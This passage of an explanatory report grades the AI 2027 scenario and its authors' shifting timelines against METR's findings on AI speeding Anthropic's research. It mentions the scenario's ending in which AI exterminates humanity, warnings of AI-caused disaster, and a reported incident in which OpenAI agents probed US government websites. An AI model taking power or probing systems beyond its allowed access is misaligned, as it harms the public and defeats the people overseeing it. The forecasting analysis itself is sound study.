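In December 2025, a sceptic could still object that nobody had observed the loop Good described in 1965, and the evidence available then largely supported this objection. METR's only completed experiment had found that AI slowed developers down, and the main sign of a benefit at Anthropic was a survey in which staff estimated their own productivity. Even with later data, METR attributes much of the acceleration of late 2025 to causes other than AI.

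METR's assessment weakens the objection, but how much depends on what counts as the loop. There is now moderately good evidence from one company that AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. Nobody has reported the loop Good imagined, in which AI designs its successors without people. People at Anthropic still decide what to try and make the most important contributions.

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to increase research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A single doubling of pace does not show this. The doubling could be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, if AI has taken over most programming at Anthropic and further gains in programming would add little to the pace of research.

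METR looked for obstacles that might cause such a levelling-off and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training computing, computing for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that better models will speed up research even more. But its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident that it found them all. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, including the part that would help settle the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments holds research back.

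Anthropic's records also can't show what would happen if AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. The company's supply of computing has kept growing, so its progress has come from both better software and more hardware. If its pace of progress tripled in 2027, some of the increase might come from new data centres, paid for by customers of the previous model. To show that software alone can sustain the acceleration, researchers would have to separate the two contributions, which would require the figures that Anthropic has withheld.

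## A detailed scenario graded as its dates arrive: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how coding agents could lead to automated AI research and then to superintelligence by about the end of 2027. It gives figures for each stage of this intelligence explosion, so METR's report on Anthropic could be compared with it. The authors estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 they raised the figure to 70–90%, partly because they had changed what they counted. These grades cover only the approach to the explosion, which is not due until 2027. The authors have also moved their own expected dates later and then earlier, by several years in one case.

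### The 2021 essay

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, posted an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of AI over the next five years.

| Year | What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right; ChatGPT came out that November |
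| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and hype is intense | Right about the hype, roughly right about the cost |
| 2024 | Hype begins to fade; the US restricts chip exports to China | Wrong about the hype; the US had restricted exports in late 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right, above all in programming |
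| Throughout | AI-generated propaganda spreads | Had not materialised by 2025 |

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed Kokotajlo's errors about chips, Diplomacy and propaganda. Alexander was not neutral, because he helped write the later scenario, AI 2027, but a neutral judge would probably also have been impressed.

It is less clear how well this record predicts the accuracy of Kokotajlo's next forecast. Many people wrote down expectations for AI in 2021, and readers remember this essay because it turned out well. Most of its correct predictions also rest on one expectation, that language models would keep improving with size, and anyone who shared it could have made them. The essay ends before any intelligence explosion, so it does not test his judgement about one.

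### From coding agents to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research, and builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ calculations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Each generation of agents writes code and runs experiments for the next, so research keeps getting faster.

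| Date in the scenario | Stage | Speed of software research, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Agents do much of the coding | 1.9 times |
| March 2027 | A superhuman coder matches the best engineers at any coding task, faster and more cheaply | About 4 times |
| Mid-2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 times |
| Autumn 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | About 50 times |
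| Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence | Far higher |

A speed of 10 means that one month brings as much progress in software as ten months would without AI. By the autumn in the scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up research only about 50-fold because there are too few chips to test their ideas.

The speed-up rises about fivefold in the first half of 2027 and fivefold again by the autumn. A real company could therefore match the scenario until the end of 2026 and never have an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the US government also turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors, and China steals the leading American model. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and AI exterminates humanity, and another in which developers slow down in time to keep control.

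*AI 2027* uses 2027 because its authors considered it the single most likely year for a superhuman coder. The most likely year can differ from the median: if 2027 had a 20% chance and no other year had more than 15%, it would be the most likely year even if the median was 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) claimed only a substantial chance of one by the end of 2027.

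So the scenario's dates could turn out wrong without disproving its authors' forecasts. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland broadly agreed that the story was meant to get a few large things about right, such as the date of superhuman AI and how sharply progress would speed up. Many of the concrete details would be wrong in any scenario.

### Grading 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means that progress was half as fast as in the scenario. (The project is the organisation Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.) The results varied a great deal:

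| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, although the graders doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. Most of the qualitative predictions also held up. Some were easy to get right, such as the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules, which was already true when the scenario came out.

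The SWE-bench forecast was made only a few months ahead, and its accuracy depends on how the model is scored. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, up from a starting score of 72%, which was less than a fifth of the expected gain. But *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, reports 80% for the same model and calls the forecast remarkably close. The higher figure probably comes from letting the model make several attempts at each problem.

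Combining the measures raises a similar problem because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so a simple average gives that category nearly half the weight. The simple average was 75%, and the median was 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred averaging within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66% and led to its headline figure of 65%.

This reduces the weight of data centres, but it doesn't answer the more serious objection that companies can build data centres and raise benchmark scores on schedule without doing research any faster. The scenario's explosion depends on faster research, and on that measure the pace was only 17%. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders replied that the figure was so low mainly because the team had changed its mind about how much AI was helping at the start.

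Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the scenario had AI multiplying the speed of research by 1.2 at the start of 2025 and by 1.5 at the end, and the authors later revise those figures to 1.05 and 1.25. The multiplier then rose by 0.2, which is 67% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the original starting point of 1.2, it rose by only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction. The reply is therefore fair about the rate of change, but it is also an admission that AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025.

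Another grade depended on an incorrect curve published with AI 2027, which didn't match the scenario's own model. METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario.

If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which would shift that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

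In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of overall progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't show that reality was catching up. They also found new misses. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but nothing like that had happened. The scenario's OpenBrain could by then protect itself against sophisticated criminals, but Lifland and his colleagues doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic was secure even against its own AI agents. The scenario was closer on China's lag behind the best American models, which was about seven months instead of the predicted six.

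### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors have revised their forecasts repeatedly since April 2025, and the milestones have changed along with the dates. The current ones are:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
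- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

No company is likely to face the choices in the first two definitions, so someone will have to judge whether these milestones have arrived. The first may also come sooner than its definition suggests, because a company could find AI more valuable than its engineers and still badly need both.

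| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Later than 2027 | Superhuman coder in 2030, general AI in 2031 | Original model |
| July 2025 | Not given here | General AI in 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's experiment in which AI slowed developers down |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032, general AI in 2035 | New model with smaller early gains from AI |
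| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In the December model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), full automation of coding arrives three to five years later than in the previous model. Much of the difference comes from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

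*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons for moving the dates earlier again. METR had improved its test, new models had done well on it, and both forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Fourth, Kokotajlo had required an Automated Coder to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success, but cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

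The August update added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second estimate starts from Kokotajlo's view that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected the gain to double every five months and the Automated Coder to arrive when programmers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

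His lower bound for the current speed was 1.04 times, from METR's second experiment with developers. From that starting point, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If the gain instead starts at his own estimate and doubles every three and a half months, the date is November 2027. Lifland and colleagues became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they admitted they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

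### The November update

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that if METR was right, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put real progress five months ahead of the scenario. All of the forecasters now considered a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

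METR's speed-up of 1.7 puts reality ahead of the scenario, even though the scenario has a speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026. This is probably because the 1.9 applies only to software research, while METR measured overall progress, some of which comes from bigger training runs. If software accounted for half of all progress and the rest did not speed up, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

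They tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
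| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they rest on overlapping evidence. Much of it comes from Anthropic, through METR's estimate, staff surveys and the company's measure of automation. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR has misjudged the cause of Anthropic's progress, several of the methods fail together. METR's range for total acceleration goes down to 1.3 times, which would allow for a much smaller contribution from AI. The last method also gave a later date once the forecasters required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

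In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. Someone who trusted the model would need evidence 24 times as likely under a large speed-up as under a small one just to reach even odds. The forecasters went past even odds based on one heavily redacted report, so they must have lost a good deal of trust in their model. They say so, and list possible reasons for its failure without settling on one. They also published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

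The April revision looks mostly like learning rather than instability, because better data on time horizons had arrived. The larger swings came from changing estimates of how much AI helps researchers before it can replace them. The forecasters lowered this estimate in 2025, partly because of an experiment with 16 developers, and raised it in November because of records from a single company. Both changes were reasonable responses to the evidence, but a forecast that depends so heavily on a poorly measured quantity will keep changing until someone measures it better. Three methods agreed in August, which gave the false impression that the forecast had settled.

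### How other forecasters reacted

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of the most alarmed responses to METR's report. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that AI would cause a disaster with very many deaths, or overthrow a government, within six months. His view is striking because he had long argued for a slow takeoff. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. The two are married, and the people who make such forecasts form a small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

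The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new dates are a step in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that people should have shortened their estimates months earlier, because the AI companies were already describing this pace.

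OpenAI published its own data later that month. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, although many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. This is good evidence against treating Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry. It also fits the earlier *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) by FutureSearch, which helped with the original forecast. FutureSearch found that only Anthropic was concentrating strongly on coding agents for its own research, while other companies prioritized consumer products.

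### Critics and replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a January 2026 Guardian report. In the same report, the risk expert Malcolm Murray argued that AI would need many more practical skills to bring about such a future, and that real-world inertia would delay it. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his own estimates had been later than 2027 from the start. Several newspapers had presented the December model as a retreat from a firm prediction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this coverage contained substantial errors.

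The blogger titotal made a more technical objection in 2025. In one version of the original model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the predicted date would hardly depend on whether today's AI could manage tasks of an hour or of a second. Lifland had already revised the model that May in response to other feedback, giving new medians of 2029 and 2030 and a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The team also challenged its critics to produce better forecasts.

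Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with AI's performance on real research tasks. At 80% success, AI systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after the OpenAI figure was adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extending METR's measurements to OpenAI's models would give about nine hours. A typical run of the scenario's original model reaches three working weeks by the end of 2026, 450 times the adjusted OpenAI figure.

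Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 expected a gap of this kind, but a tenfold difference explains only part of the gap he found. He also finds that it widened between June and October.

These figures count strongly against the expectation that AI will replace researchers within months. They matter less for METR's finding, which doesn't require AI to complete long projects alone. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it had not ruled out every other input.

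### Scoring a warning that people may act on

The original forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had later been unclear about this assumption, and that what some of them meant differed from what their supplementary material implied. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can be much higher than the overall probability of the event. Suppose a slowdown has a 40% chance, and TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without one and a 10% chance with one. The overall probability is then 34%, so quoting the 50% without its condition overstates the forecast.

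Companies did interrupt their work in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. These interruptions were too short to explain a large miss. Two weeks is about 2% of the time between the scenario's publication and the date it gives for a superhuman coder. By early December, Mowshowitz was reviewing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*.

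The pauses followed security incidents, so they are not evidence that the scenario changed what companies did. It may still have influenced people. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about competition with China. A warning like this could lead governments to restrain AI companies, or it could convince them that they are in a race and must go faster.

If a long pause prevents an intelligence explosion, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast would have come true. It would be fairest to leave the final date unscored and score everything that came due before the pause. For a short pause, a grader could extend the deadline by the pause's length. Both rules need a definition of a slowdown agreed in advance, such as a minimum length and a minimum share of the leading companies' training. Otherwise the authors could blame any miss on a minor delay,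 and critics could ignore a pause that mattered.

### What falls due in 2027

| Deadline | Claim |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", which matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields |
| March 2027 | The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* |
| Mid-2027 | Research runs ten times as fast in *AI 2027*; an Automated Coder arrives if reality moves at 75% of the scenario's pace |
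| Autumn 2027 | The superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* |
| End of 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher, "likely" according to the November update |
| End of 2027 | TED-AI, at 35–65% |
| End of 2027 or early 2028 | Superintelligence in *AI 2027* |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the first of these about a 6% chance and praised Anthropic for making a prediction, but asked for a more precise one. The November forecasts are more precise, but one year's outcome is limited evidence about probabilities like these. If no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that will count only slightly more against someone who gave it a 60% chance than against Mowshowitz, who gave it a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
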